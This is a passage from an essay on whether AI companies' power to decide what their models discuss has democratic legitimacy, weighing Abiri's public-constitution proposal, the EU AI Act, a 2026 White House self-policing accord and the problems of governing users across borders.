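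The proposal has practical weaknesses, and Abiri calls it a thought experiment. It assumes that training a model on written principles works as well as developers claim. Companies can't keep retraining models that are already in use, so someone who won a case might have to wait until the next model for any change. American companies might also argue that the constitution forced them to express the government's opinions. They could cite a 1943 US Supreme Court ruling that schools couldn't make children salute the flag, and a 2014 federal court ruling that treated a search engine's choice of results as protected speech. Abiri replies that another view of free speech lets the state act to enrich public debate, but he leaves the question open.

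The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the riskiest models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, have a model evaluated, order a company to withdraw it and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the Act, so the Commission's power over the companies has a democratic source.

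The Act gives no such backing to the companies' power over their users. It regulates how companies use that power and restricts some of the ends they can use it for. A developer that meets all its duties under the Act may sell its model in Europe, but the public still hasn't chosen what the model will refuse to discuss.

It also shows how slow democratic bodies can be. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and legislators were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out the following year. They added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, won't apply until December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

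Lazar acknowledges that legislation is unlikely to deal promptly with problems such as disinformation and surveillance, and that for now nobody else will if companies don't. This gives companies a reason to act, but at best only temporary authority. Someone who directs traffic after a crash should hand over when the police arrive, even if she is better at it. Legislators can shorten the wait by setting broad aims in law and leaving the details to an agency that can revise them quickly. Ovadya and colleagues' fourth level would also help, because its public process starts automatically.

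The White House accord of September 2026 took much less time, because it is only a promise. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it. The companies, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

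The accord gives the companies' power little democratic backing. An elected president signed it, but Congress didn't vote on it, and its provisions concern how the companies will supervise themselves. None of them gives a company the right to set the terms on which people search or learn, or gives the public a way to take that power away. The accord regulates the companies' conduct, but more weakly than the AI Act does, because a company can break its promise without legal penalty.

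### Power across borders

Even a perfect American law would leave a problem, because most users of American AI systems can't vote in American elections. If authority has to come from the community subject to the power, no existing body can authorise a company to govern users in Kenya, Brazil and Germany at once. A similar problem arises if a developer changes its model everywhere to comply with European law, because Kenyans will then live under a rule that Europeans made.

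Abiri thinks no single global arrangement would win recognition everywhere, so he suggests common basic rules with local additions. This could work for matters where countries can differ without affecting one another, such as what a chatbot tells people about voting. But he admits in his proposal for public constitutions that large companies may not want to adapt their models to each country, and that small or poor countries may be unable to force them to. A developer might lose a tenth of its revenue by leaving Europe but very little by leaving a country of two million people.

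Kolt and colleagues point out that even deciding which country's law applies can be difficult. Suppose a company in California runs a chatbot on servers in Ireland, and a man in Kenya uses it to write about a woman in India. The law of any of the four places might be relevant. Somebody has to decide which law the system will follow, and if the developer does, it is also choosing which legislature's authority to recognize.

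Local rules can't settle decisions that affect everyone. If a company releases a powerful model that anybody can download and modify, even a country that voted against the release will be affected. Ovadya and colleagues note that panels chosen by lottery can represent a population of any size, including the whole world. A world panel could give a company or a group of governments far better advice about such a release than their own citizens alone could. But people who weren't picked would have had only an equal chance of a seat, and they couldn't vote the panel out if they disagreed with it.
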